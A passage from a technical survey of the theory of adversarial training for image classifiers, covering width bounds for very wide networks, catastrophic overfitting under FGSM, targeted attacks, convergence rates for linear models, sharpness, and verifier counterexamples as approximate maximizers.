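For two hidden layers, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required width is 2¹⁶ × 10⁷, or about 6.6 × 10¹¹ neurons per layer, ignoring constant factors. Each trained layer would have about 4 × 10²³ weights and could move by only about one part in 10¹² of its norm. Training would take 400 rounds. This number doesn't depend on the width m, because the region in which the weights can move shrinks as 1/√m while the gradient grows as √m. Doubling the depth multiplies the required width by 65,536, so adding layers only weakens the bound, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

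Theorem 5.1 is a milder version for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The width needs to be only of order R⁴/ε², which is 100 in the same example. The projection is unnecessary because, by the distance inequality, a step can take θ farther from θ̂ only if L_A(θₜ) is already below φ(θ̂) or barely above it. So if the weights ever leave the region, training must have reached its target in some earlier round.

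### Whether a robust network exists nearby

These bounds are useful only if some network near the random initialization has a low robust loss. As the width grows, the functions that the linear approximation can represent approach a fixed family described by the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients in θ at those inputs. Gao and colleagues first assume that, for any desired accuracy, this family contains a function that fits each training label to that accuracy across the example's whole allowed set (Assumption 5.2). They then prove that, under this assumption, some network near initialization has a robust loss below ε if the width is large enough (Theorem 5.2).

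They prove the assumption for one activation function, the squared ReLU. The proof requires that allowed sets with different labels not overlap, even after one is reflected through the origin, because this kernel can represent only functions with f(x) = f(−x). The width then grows as (1/ε)^(d+1). For images of handwritten digits, with d = 784 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁷⁸⁵ neurons, ignoring constants.

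The exponent comes from converting an average error into a worst-case one. The proof starts from an approximation result that controls the mean squared error over the whole sphere of inputs. But an attack looks for the worst input, and an error of size ε confined to a small ball around that input hardly affects the mean. To rule out such an error, the proof has to reduce the mean squared error to about ε^(d+1).

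Theorem 6.1 shows that fitting data robustly takes more capacity than fitting the training points alone. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Some families of networks with a VC dimension of order n log n can fit any n training points. But a family that can fit any n well-separated points together with a ball of fixed radius around each must have a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the input dimension.

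The proof constructs a set of points that such a family can label arbitrarily. The points form n/2 tight clusters, placed far apart, with d points in each. For any labelling of a cluster, some plane separates the positive points from the negative ones. If the cluster is small enough compared with the balls, one ball on each side of the plane covers all the points on that side. A function that robustly fits these n balls therefore labels all nd/2 points correctly. For 1,000 training images with 784 pixels, this is 392,000 points. The theorem shows that some extra capacity is necessary, but the bound is far below the widths that the convergence proofs require.

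### Separated data and polynomial width

Zhang and colleagues avoid the exponential dependence on d for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They assume that every two training points are at least a distance s apart and define the separation γ by

γ ≤ s(s − 2r).

So γ can be positive only if the allowed sets do not touch. For random points in high dimension, s is about 1.22. They take r to be at most 0.05 in practice, which allows γ to be about 1.38.

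All inputs have length 1, so the distance between two inputs determines their inner product. An input within r of the training point xᵢ has an inner product with xᵢ of at least 1 − r²/2. An input within r of any other training point is at least s − r from xᵢ, so its inner product with xᵢ is at most 1 − (s − r)²/2. Between these two values lies a gap of width s(s − 2r)/2, which is at least γ/2. Let q be a function of one variable that is close to 1 above the gap and close to 0 below it. Then

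f\*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ · x)

is close to the correct label everywhere in every allowed set.

A polynomial of degree (24/γ) ln(48n/ε) is accurate enough to serve as q. The degree doesn't depend on d because q takes a single number as input. Random ReLU neurons can approximate a polynomial of an inner product, and the number of neurons required grows only polynomially with d. Gao and colleagues relied on the kernel's ability to represent arbitrary smooth functions of d variables, whereas this construction needs only n copies of one simple function.

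By Theorem 5.3, if the width is polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), some network near the random start has φ at most ε. Theorem 5.2 gives the regret bound for this kind of network, with no projection step needed. Combining the two gives Theorem 4.1: after order R²/ε² rounds with a step size of order ε/m^(1/3), the best round has L_A at most ε.

The required widths are still enormous. The regret bound alone requires at least n⁸ and at least (R²/ε)²⁴ neurons, both of which equal 10²⁴ when n = 1,000, R = 1 and ε = 0.1. The 24th power comes from omitting the projection. Without it, the network must be wide enough that its weights would stay in the near-linear region even if every step moved them in the same direction.

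The existence proof requires a far larger width. With γ = 1.38 and the same n and ε, the polynomial can have degree 228, and following its coefficients through the proof gives a width above 10⁸²⁰. This is no improvement on 10⁷⁸⁵ for the digit images, but the proof does improve on the earlier bound in higher dimensions. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, for which Gao and colleagues' formula gives about 10³⁰⁷³, while Zhang and colleagues' width grows only polynomially with d. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the exponent 1/γ, which grows without bound as the allowed sets approach one another, can also be removed.

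### What the guarantee covers

All these theorems allow an attack that returns every training point unchanged. For that attack, they guarantee only that ordinary training reaches a low ordinary loss. Gao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that adversarial training finds a robust classifier, but the corollary behind that conclusion bounds only L_A, and they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the guarantee covers only the attack used in training.

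If the attack comes within δ of the maximum in the best round, which is the one that training keeps, then φ is at most ε + δ there. The attack could be poor in every other round. This requirement is weaker than in the theorems for weakly convex losses, where the errors of all rounds entered the bound. A complete verifier could provide an attack this accurate. Gao and colleagues mention that their analysis extends to training on certified upper bounds of the loss, such as interval bounds.

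The guarantee also covers only the best round, which may not be the last. In practice this is a small restriction, because the training loop computes L_A and can save the parameters that give the lowest value. The larger risk is that L_A is lowest at parameters where the attack fails.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can end in this way. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several attacks at r = 8/255. They tested both the final network and the checkpoint that did best on held-out images. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. APGD is a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

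| Training attack | Checkpoint | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Best | 81.96 | 94.26 | 42.64 | 41.56 |
| FGSM | Last | 75.43 | 94.22 | 1.49 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Best | 83.71 | 51.98 | 46.74 | 44.36 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Last | 83.21 | 47.39 | 39.90 | 42.62 |

The final FGSM-trained network correctly classified 94% of the test images under FGSM but none under APGD. Its accuracy was higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, so FGSM was making the images easier to classify. Because APGD found a counterexample for every test image, the average worst-case cross-entropy loss on the test set was at least ln 2, or about 0.69. These results don't conflict with the theorems, because a low loss against FGSM would satisfy them.

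This collapse is usually called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM climbs rapidly. If the loss becomes sharply curved near the training points, as Tramèr and colleagues described, FGSM returns harmless inputs and the network in effect trains on clean data.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network much more often. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. It started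 to fall only 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, so measurements taken once per epoch would miss the decline.

Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network, and reran FGSM along the way. The training-attack loss L_A varied by no more than 7.5% on this path, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. L_A was therefore almost flat along the path, so its gradient did little to push the weights back toward the robust average.

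This complicates the explanation by Tramèr and colleagues, in which a network reaches a degenerate minimum by making the attack fail. The collapsed network in Pan's experiment did not have a lower L_A than the robust one, so minimizing L_A did not favor the collapse. Pan suggests that noise from random batches made the weights drift. But a running average would mostly cancel out noise, and Pan reports that in plain FGSM training a persistent bias eventually shifts the average too. Something besides noise seems to be moving the weights in that case, and the flat loss does not explain what it is.

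As a remedy, Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. The reset failed for plain FGSM training because of the bias. Combined with a training loss that also penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and altered images, it prevented the collapse in every run, whereas half the runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the reset. The reset depends on information that L_A does not contain, and the attack that supplies this information must be strong enough. When measured with 3-step PGD, accuracy rose to 86% on networks that 10-step PGD broke.

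Other remedies change the attack, for example by starting FGSM from a random point or adapting its step size to each image. Researchers agree less on the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsing network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger, and says that there is still no systematic explanation.

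### Cross-entropy as the attack's goal

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training would have a problem even with a perfect attack. The aim is to reduce classification errors, but training uses cross-entropy instead because gradient methods need a smooth function. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise. Minimizing this bound is a sound way to lower the error, but maximizing it need not raise the error, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy may miss a misclassification that it could have caused.

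They give an example with K classes, shown here for K = 10. Suppose that at one allowed input the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The network classifies this input correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.11, or about 2.21. At a second allowed input, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so it misclassifies the input, but the loss is only about 0.71. An exact maximizer of cross-entropy therefore returns the first input, not the counterexample.

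For each wrong class j, their alternative attack searches for the allowed input that maximizes (score of j) − (score of the correct class), then returns the input with the largest difference over all j. If the search is exact, this largest difference is positive exactly when a counterexample exists. Boetius and colleagues use the same quantity, with its sign reversed, as their satisfaction function for verifying local robustness. Training still minimizes the cross-entropy at the returned input, so the attack and the training optimize different functions.

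Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". With 30 steps, it came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, although AutoAttack used more steps and several restarts. Training with a 10-step version gave a final network that classified 85.3% of clean images and 44.1% of APGD images correctly, compared with 83.2% and 42.6% for PGD training. At their best checkpoints, the two methods were nearly equal under APGD, at 44.3% and 44.4%. BETA's advantage in the final network comes from avoiding robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on test images late in training. However, BETA takes more computation because it runs a separate search for every wrong class.

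The objection is right about attacks, but its conclusion that training on maximized cross-entropy guarantees no improvement in robustness is too strong. If the maximum loss around a training point is below ln 2 (about 0.69), there is no counterexample there, whichever input attains the maximum. In the example, reducing the worst-case loss from 2.21 to below this threshold would have corrected the second input too. The objection does apply when training cannot bring the loss that low, which is normal for image classifiers that fail on about half of their attacked test images. The regret argument holds for either attack because it allows any rule for choosing the inputs.

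### Real networks and the near-linear regime

The theorems describe networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and such networks may not be able to be robust at all. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) study networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, in which every weight vector stays within C/√m of its start, for a constant C. They prove that, with high probability, all such networks misclassify at least 90% of inputs under an attack of radius about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension and inputs have length 1. A single gradient step is enough for the attack because, near a random start, the output is of order 1 while its gradient with respect to the input has length of order √d, so a step of length about 1/√d can change the output's sign. The result holds however the network was trained, including by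 adversarial training.

They add that Gao and colleagues' assumption of a robust network nearby may therefore be false. The two results are compatible, however, because the impossibility theorem applies only to widths between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), and the width at which Gao and colleagues prove that a robust network exists is far above that range. Zhang and colleagues let each weight vector move much farther, by R/m^(1/6) instead of C/√m in units where the initial weights are of order 1.

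The range of widths is also a weakness of the impossibility theorem. Ignoring constants, the range is empty until d reaches about 3 million, so the theorem doesn't apply to small images. The experiments are more informative for these. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply at a radius of about 1/√d, and that it improved when they let the weights move farther from their starting values.

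Measurements on full-sized networks also show that the weights move too far for the theory, which assumes a near-linear regime where the tangent kernel stays fixed. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tracked the kernel in 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It changed rapidly in the first few epochs and settled within about 30 of the 100 epochs. Adversarial training led to a different kernel from ordinary training. A real network may thus become nearly linear in its weights around a point reached by training, rather than around its random start.

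The early changes seem to produce much of the robustness. Loo and colleagues froze the kernel at the end of adversarial training, discarded the classifier and trained a new, exactly linear one on clean images only. It classified 55.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at a radius of 4/255, compared with 51.8% for the original network. In a separate experiment, they ran adversarial training on a frozen kernel from ordinary training and reached 76.1% under PGD. In this second phase, when the kernel is frozen, the loss is convex in the weights and the regret argument applies without any near-linearity error. The theory does not cover the first phase, which produces the kernel.

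Even the later stability may be temporary. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) found that the kernel hardly changed between about epoch 10 and epoch 100 on CIFAR-10, but changed sharply again once the step size was reduced.

Recent theory for very wide networks has shifted its focus from training loss to robustness on new inputs, which long training can harm. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, prove that a wide network under prolonged adversarial training degenerates into the network that training without an attack would have produced. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies ordinary training for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. With early stopping, the worst-case error on new inputs falls at the best achievable rate as the data set grows. If training continues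 to the smoothest function that fits the data exactly (the one with the smallest kernel norm), that error diverges. Both results rely on the near-linear approximation, and the 2026 paper leaves networks whose kernel changes during training as an open problem.

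## Step sizes and rates in linear and two-layer models

For a linear classifier, the attack has an exact solution, so δ is zero and any convergence problem comes from the step size or from kinks in φ.

### The worst-case margin

A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ · x. With a label y of +1 or −1, the margin y(θ · x) is positive when the prediction is right. Changing the input by u changes the margin by y(θ · u). The dual norm ‖θ‖\* is the largest value of θ · u over all changes of length at most 1, so an attack of radius r can lower the margin by at most r‖θ‖\*:

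worst-case margin = y(θ · x) − r‖θ‖\*.

For a box, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For a Euclidean ball, it is the ordinary length of θ.

The logistic loss at margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and φ is its average over the worst-case margins. A training step adds (η/n) Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ′ to θ, where xᵢ′ is the worst allowed input and λᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class at xᵢ′.

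Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use an example with two training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and a box attack with r = 1/4. At θ = (0, 0) every allowed input has the same loss, so φ has a kink there, and by convention the attack leaves the points unchanged. Both λs are 1/2, and a step with η = 2 leads to θ = (0.5, 0.375). The clean margins are now 0.344 and 0.438. The attack lowers each by 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.219, to 0.125 and 0.219. φ has fallen from 0.693 to 0.611. Both weights are now positive, so the worst inputs are (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The next step uses these inputs and leads to θ = (0.729, 0.486), where φ is 0.579.

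If training continues, θ grows without limit and its direction approaches (1, 0). That classifier is correct on every box of radius up to 0.5, the most that any linear classifier can achieve here. Ordinary training on the same points would approach the direction (2, 1), which gives a classifier that is correct only up to radius 0.417.

### Rates on separable data

Let γ be the largest radius at which some linear classifier is correct on every allowed input. When r is below γ, φ can get arbitrarily close to zero, but only as θ grows to infinity. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that when r is above γ, φ has a finite minimizer, which ordinary training would also find with a suitable penalty on ‖θ‖\*.

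For Euclidean attacks with r below γ and inputs of length at most 1, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that φ falls at a rate of ln²(t)/t after t steps of logistic regression. Subgradient methods on a convex function with kinks normally achieve only 1/√t. The faster rate is possible because r‖θ‖ has its only kink at θ = 0, and training moves away from that point at the first step and never returns. The curvature of r‖θ‖ is still high near zero, so every step after the first must satisfy

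η ≤ 1 / [2r/(γ − r) + (1 + r)²].

With γ = 0.5, the cap is 0.58 at r = 0.1 and 0.10 at r = 0.4. The bound on φ also contains a factor of 1/(γ − r)². For 100 training points, it guarantees that no counterexample remains after about 240,000 steps at r = 0.1 and about 45 million at r = 0.4. If each step uses one random point and the method averages the parameters over all steps, the cap is the smaller of 1 and 2/(1 + r)², which does not shrink as r approaches γ.

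A simpler method shows where γ − r comes from. Charles and colleagues adapt the Perceptron so that it adds yx′ to θ only when the current point has a worst-case margin of zero or less. Each update raises the inner product of θ with the best unit-length classifier by at least γ − r, and raises the squared length of θ by at most (1 + r)². After T updates, T(γ − r) is therefore at most (1 + r)√T, so T is at most ((1 + r)/(γ − r))². This allows at most 7 updates at r = 0.1 and 196 at r = 0.4.

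Adversarial training can reach a given margin far faster than ordinary training. Suppose the only training point is (1, 0) and θ starts at (0, 5). Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the second input is zero, and the first weight grows only like ln t. With η = 1, the classifier needs about 30,000 steps to withstand a Euclidean attack of radius 0.9. Adversarial training with r = 0.9 also subtracts a multiple of θ at each step, which shrinks the second weight, and it reaches the same margin in 7 steps. Charles and colleagues use this example for a lower bound on ordinary training, but the exponent they state is too large.

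Li and colleagues prove a speed-up of this kind for the direction of θ. With Euclidean attacks, adversarial and ordinary training both approach the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies farthest from the training points. After T steps, the error is of order 1/ln T for ordinary training and 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, for adversarial training if γ − r is also of order 1/√T. The part of θ that points in the wrong direction stays bounded, so the error shrinks as fast as θ grows, and θ grows faster when r is close to γ because the gradients stay large.

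Using this result requires knowing γ and T in advance. With a fixed radius, θ again grows only logarithmically. At the tuned radius, the bound on φ no longer goes to zero, so the benefit is to the clean loss and the margin. In a test on images of the digits 2 and 9, using PGD attacks and a network with one hidden layer, adversarial training lowered the clean loss faster than ordinary training, though the advantage shrank as the network got wider.

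The limit is different for other attacks. Li and colleagues show that θ approaches the maximum-margin classifier for an enlarged data set containing every allowed input around every training point. In the two-point example, this classifier has direction (1, 0). Their step sizes for box attacks have to shrink exponentially in r√d, where d is the input dimension. For d = 784 and r = 0.3, the exponential factor alone is about 1/4,400.

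### Slow margins in ordinary training

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove that the slow 1/ln t rate also occurs in a nonlinear network. They study training without an attack. The network has two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1, so the most robust decision threshold is 0. The distance from the network's threshold to 0 shrinks at exactly the rate 1/ln t for any fixed step size η up to 0.5 and almost every initialization that classifies both points correctly.

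The threshold is the difference between the two biases divided by a term that grows like ln t. The difference settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. In about 10% of successful runs this constant is at least 1, so getting within 0.01 of the best margin takes roughly e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, steps. Reaching a good margin takes far fewer steps. When the constant is 1, 10,000 steps bring the threshold to around 0.1. Nobody has shown whether adversarial training would speed this network up as it does a linear classifier.

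### Large steps and box attacks

For a fixed data set and a box attack with r below γ, Feng and Paudice remove Li and colleagues' restriction on the step size. Starting from θ = 0 with any constant step size η, θ approaches the same robust direction with an error of order ln(ln t)/ln t. The two-point example attains this rate, so no better general bound is possible. φ falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, but with constants that depend on the data set.

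Those constants matter. Feng and Paudice recount that in ordinary logistic regression, large steps make the loss erratic at first but speed up training overall. A step size proportional to T gives a loss of order 1/T² after T steps, instead of 1/T. They prove that no such general speed-up exists under box attacks. For any r below 2 and any T above 64/r, they construct a data set on which φ is still at least ln(1 + r/192) after T steps, whatever the step size.

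The data set has a single training point,

x = (2, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small entries.

If r = 1 and T = 65, then q is 16,900 and x has about 286 million small entries, although its Euclidean length is only √5. The attack can lower the first entry only from 2 to 1 but can reverse the sign of all the others, so a robust classifier must use only the first entry.

The first step, at θ = 0, uses the clean point and gives every small entry a slightly positive weight. The attack then makes those entries negative, and the next step pushes their weights past zero, to as low as about −η. The attack reverses the entries again, and the weights keep crossing zero. Each weight is small, but 286 million of them together greatly lower the worst-case margin.

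No step size avoids the problem:

- If η is below about 0.015, the first entry contributes at most 65η, or 0.98, to the worst-case margin after 65 steps. The other entries contribute nothing positive, so φ is at least 0.32.
- If η is larger, the oscillating weights keep the worst-case margin below −16, so φ is above 16.

Ordinary training on the same point with η = 10 reaches a margin of 25 in one step, with a loss of about 10⁻¹¹.

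Under box attacks, φ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. The robust solution has nearly all its weights at zero, so these kinks cause the oscillation. Euclidean attacks cause no such kinks, and the lower bound doesn't carry over to them. On Feng and Paudice's data sets, φ converges to zero but rises at infinitely many steps, whereas in ordinary training the loss eventually falls at every step.

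The theorem rules out any guarantee that depends only on the length of the inputs and the robust margin. It is less informative about any particular problem, because the dimension of its example grows as 16T⁴. The smallest case it covers has about 19 million dimensions, far more than the images in these experiments have, so a bound that also depends on dimension could still show a speed-up on them.

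### Refitting instead of taking steps

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training with a more drastic update may never converge, even for a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features. In each round, the attacker finds the exact worst inputs for the current classifier, and the learner then replaces the classifier with the one that fits those inputs best.

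A single non-robust feature is enough to produce a cycle. Suppose it equals 0.1y, and the attack can change it by 0.3. If its weight is positive, the attack moves the feature to −0.2y. The best fit to that data has a negative weight, so the attack now moves the feature to 0.4y, and the next fit has a positive weight again. The small entries in Feng and Paudice's example behave the same way. Refitting has no step size to reduce, but with gradient steps the weight overshoots zero by at most 0.4η, so a smaller η makes the oscillation smaller.

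Balcan and colleagues also prove that the game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would change alone, and that the equilibrium classifier is robust. The alternation therefore misses a robust solution that exists. Their result does not contradict the convergence theorems for gradient steps, which concern a different update.

Keeping the inputs from earlier rounds prevents the cycle on separable data, since the best classifier separates all of them with a margin of at least γ − r. But Charles and colleagues show that if the learner may refit with any classifier that separates the original points and all past adversarial inputs, it can keep choosing ones with a small margin for a number of rounds exponential in d. This can happen because high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and an input that rules out one poor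 classifier may leave the rest available.

### Constant steps on random samples

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyzes adversarial training with Euclidean attacks when every step uses one new random sample. The data come from one or two Gaussian distributions, and the method solves the inner maximization exactly. As the dimension grows, the random learning curve concentrates around a deterministic curve described by a system of differential equations.

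For regression with squared loss and a single Gaussian, no constant step size guarantees that each step brings θ closer to the minimizer of the robust loss. Such step sizes do exist for ordinary least squares without label noise, because the best θ fits every sample perfectly and the gradients vanish as training approaches it. Under attack, the loss on a sample is proportional to (|θ · x − y| + r‖θ‖)², which stays positive even for a perfect fit. Steps on individual samples therefore still move θ at the minimizer, and θ converges only if the steps shrink, as with the kinks in the theorem for weakly convex losses. Sabelli also shows that the robust loss evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a changing step size and a changing penalty on ‖θ‖².

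### Sharpness

For networks, researchers often study the step size η through sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any parameter direction. If the loss is smooth and sharpness stays below 2/η, every full-batch gradient step lowers the loss. In ordinary full-batch training, sharpness typically rises to 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

Feng and Paudice found a different pattern in adversarial training, where sharpness rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with squared loss and full-batch gradient descent, and saw this pattern under both box and Euclidean attacks. When they changed the inputs at random at every step instead of attacking them, the curves resembled those of ordinary training. The decline therefore seems to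 come from the attack and not merely from changing inputs.

They prove a similar effect in a model with two parameters, a and b, where the loss depends on the product ab and the attack can shift a by up to r. Without an attack, every point with ab = 0 is a minimizer, and training from suitable starting points ends with sharpness just below 2/η. With an attack, only b = 0 gives zero loss, and for small enough η the final sharpness is of order η + r². For η = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the final sharpness is a few hundredths with the attack and nearly 200 without it.

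The experiments measured curvature with the adversarial inputs held fixed, so they do not show that adversarial training can safely use larger steps. The adversarial inputs change in response to each step, and in the linear example above this change makes the loss rise.

### Proofs that the attack succeeds

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, bound the computation needed for both the attack and the training. They study a two-class network with one hidden layer of any width m. Its activation, leaky ReLU, keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1. The output weights are fixed, here at ±1/√m.

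Here training minimizes ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, but the attack maximizes −ln(1 + e^z), the same curve reflected through the origin. Both functions increase as z falls, so with two classes they have the same exact maximizer, but their gradients differ in size. At z = 10, where the network is confident and correct, the slope in z has magnitude about 0.00005 for the usual loss and almost 1 for the reflected loss. An attack that follows the raw gradient therefore leaves confident regions much faster with the reflected loss. The reflected loss would make no difference to a PGD attack that uses only the signs of the gradient.

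Let p\* be the probability of the wrong class at the worst allowed input, and p the probability at the best input PGD finds in N steps of size α. If α is at most 1/‖θ‖² and a strong enough attack exists, then

p\* ≤ 2p + 4r²/(αN).

Even with unlimited steps, PGD is guaranteed to reach only half the worst-case probability p\*. If p\* is 0.6, PGD may return an input with p = 0.3, which the network still classifies correctly. This guarantee therefore does not provide the small δ that Jin and colleagues' theorem requires, but it is enough to bound the rate of serious failures.

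The training half of the proof resembles the Perceptron argument. It assumes that a linear classifier separates the data with a Euclidean margin γ greater than r. Like the theorems for very wide networks, it holds for any attack that returns allowed inputs. Those theorems need steps that shrink as the width grows, but here the step size can be as large as 1/(R + r)², where R bounds the length of the inputs.

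Together, the two halves bound the error under the worst possible attack, on new inputs as well as the training set. In the linear case (s = 1) with R = 1, γ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, reaching an expected robust error of at most 20% takes no more than about 97,000 training steps and, in the worst case, 9 billion attack steps in total.

For nonlinear networks, the guarantee establishes robustness only if the activation is fairly close to linear. An input counts as a failure only if the attack can push its margin, divided by ‖θ‖, below −2r(1 − s). Moving an input by r changes this normalized margin by at most r. So if s is 1/2 or less, an input that the network classifies correctly without an attack never counts as a failure, even if an attack can change its classification. The theorem then bounds only mistakes on clean inputs. Mianjy and Arora offer a version with an arbitrarily small threshold,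 but it shrinks the network's output by the same factor, so the limitation remains.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the attack alone and does not require separable data. It proves that, for a two-layer network with squared loss, projected gradient ascent reaches a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps with high probability. Reaching a local maximum does not bound δ, however. The analysis also indicates that smaller inputs give a more regular loss surface and faster convergence early in training.

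## Verifier counterexamples as approximate maximizers

No analysis of PGD so far shows that it comes close to the maximum loss of a general network. A verifier can guarantee this, but the δ it guarantees depends on when it stops searching and which function it maximizes.

For local robustness, the violation at an allowed input x′ is the quantity that the BETA attack maximizes:

v(x′) = max over wrong classes j of [(score of j) − (score of the correct class)].

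If training used the violation as the loss, δ would be the largest violation in the allowed set minus the violation at the input the verifier returned.

### Measuring δ

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu et al., 2020) describes how to turn a yes-or-no verifier into an optimizer. The simplest way is bisection, in which the verifier checks whether the violation can exceed some value d. If it can, the verifier returns an input whose violation exceeds d, and d becomes a lower bound on the maximum. Otherwise d becomes an upper bound. Each check halves the interval between the bounds, so 17 checks narrow an interval of width 10 to less than 0.0001, the paper's tolerance. The input that gave the last lower bound then has a δ below 0.0001.

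Building the maximization into the verifier's own search is usually faster. The search divides the allowed set into pieces and computes an upper bound on each. An example is the function from the discussion of Danskin's theorem with θ = 0.5,

x′ − 2 · max(0, x′ − 0.5),

with x′ between 0 and 1. Its maximum is 0.5. Suppose PGD has stopped too early, at x′ = 0.4, where the value is 0.4. Since the ReLU term is never negative, the function is at most x′, and so at most 1. This crude bound already shows that δ is at most 0.6. Now split the interval at 0.5. On the left half the ReLU is off and the function is x′, which is at most 0.5. On the right half the ReLU is on and the function is 1 − x′, which is also at most 0.5. The bound on δ falls to 0.1, its exact value.

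*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that does this for large networks. It runs PGD on each piece to find good inputs, computes a certified upper bound on each piece, and discards any piece whose bound is no higher than the best value found so far. The search can stop at any time, and the highest remaining bound minus the best value found is then a valid upper bound on δ. PGD alone produces an input but no upper bound to compare it with.

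Strong and colleagues compared exact maxima with the values that gradient attacks reached on small networks. FGSM and PGD sometimes fell well short, while L-BFGS, which also estimates curvature, came closest. On networks that estimate an aircraft's position from a runway image of 128 pixels, the best exact tool averaged 17.5 seconds per query, while PGD typically took about 0.2 seconds. At that rate, one round of training on 1,000 points with the exact tool would take almost five hours for a single wrong class. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units and a limit of two hours per query, no tool solved more than 97 of 180 queries.

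### Stopping at the first counterexample

The same program can often serve as either kind of verifier. Boetius and colleagues modified the verifier ERAN to run in two modes. In early-exit mode, its solver stops at the first input where the satisfaction function falls below a small negative threshold. In optimal mode, the solver continues until it proves that no input has a larger violation, and it searches every branch even after one produces a counterexample.

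An early exit guarantees only that the violation is positive, so δ can be almost as large as the worst violation. For the single neuron with θ = 4, an early-exit verifier could return x = 0.16, where the cross-entropy is 0.71. The cross-entropy at the maximizer x = 1 is 3.43, so δ is 2.72 for this loss. Every counterexample has a cross-entropy above ln 2 (about 0.69), so δ is always less than the maximum loss minus ln 2.

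In practice, early-exit counterexamples can be stronger than this. The standard procedure that Li and colleagues describe first runs PGD from many starting points and stops immediately if PGD finds a violation. In that case, the verifier's counterexample is a PGD output. Its violation may be large, but it comes without an upper bound, so δ is unknown, as it is for PGD.

If an early-exit verifier proves that there is no counterexample, it has no input to return, and training must use another input, such as the original training point. The proof means that no wrong class outscores the correct one anywhere in the allowed set, so the cross-entropy there is at most ln K for K classes. With ten classes, δ is therefore at most 2.30. An optimal verifier that maximizes v can still return the input closest to misclassification. One that minimizes Boetius and colleagues' satisfaction function may return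 any allowed input, because that function is zero at every correctly classified input. A verifier that runs out of time may provide neither a counterexample nor a proof.

### The gap between violation and cross-entropy

Even an optimal verifier may miss the maximum of the training loss, because it maximizes v and training usually minimizes cross-entropy. To bound the difference, replace the maximum in v with a smooth version:

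s(x′) = ln Σ exp[(score of j) − (score of the correct class)],

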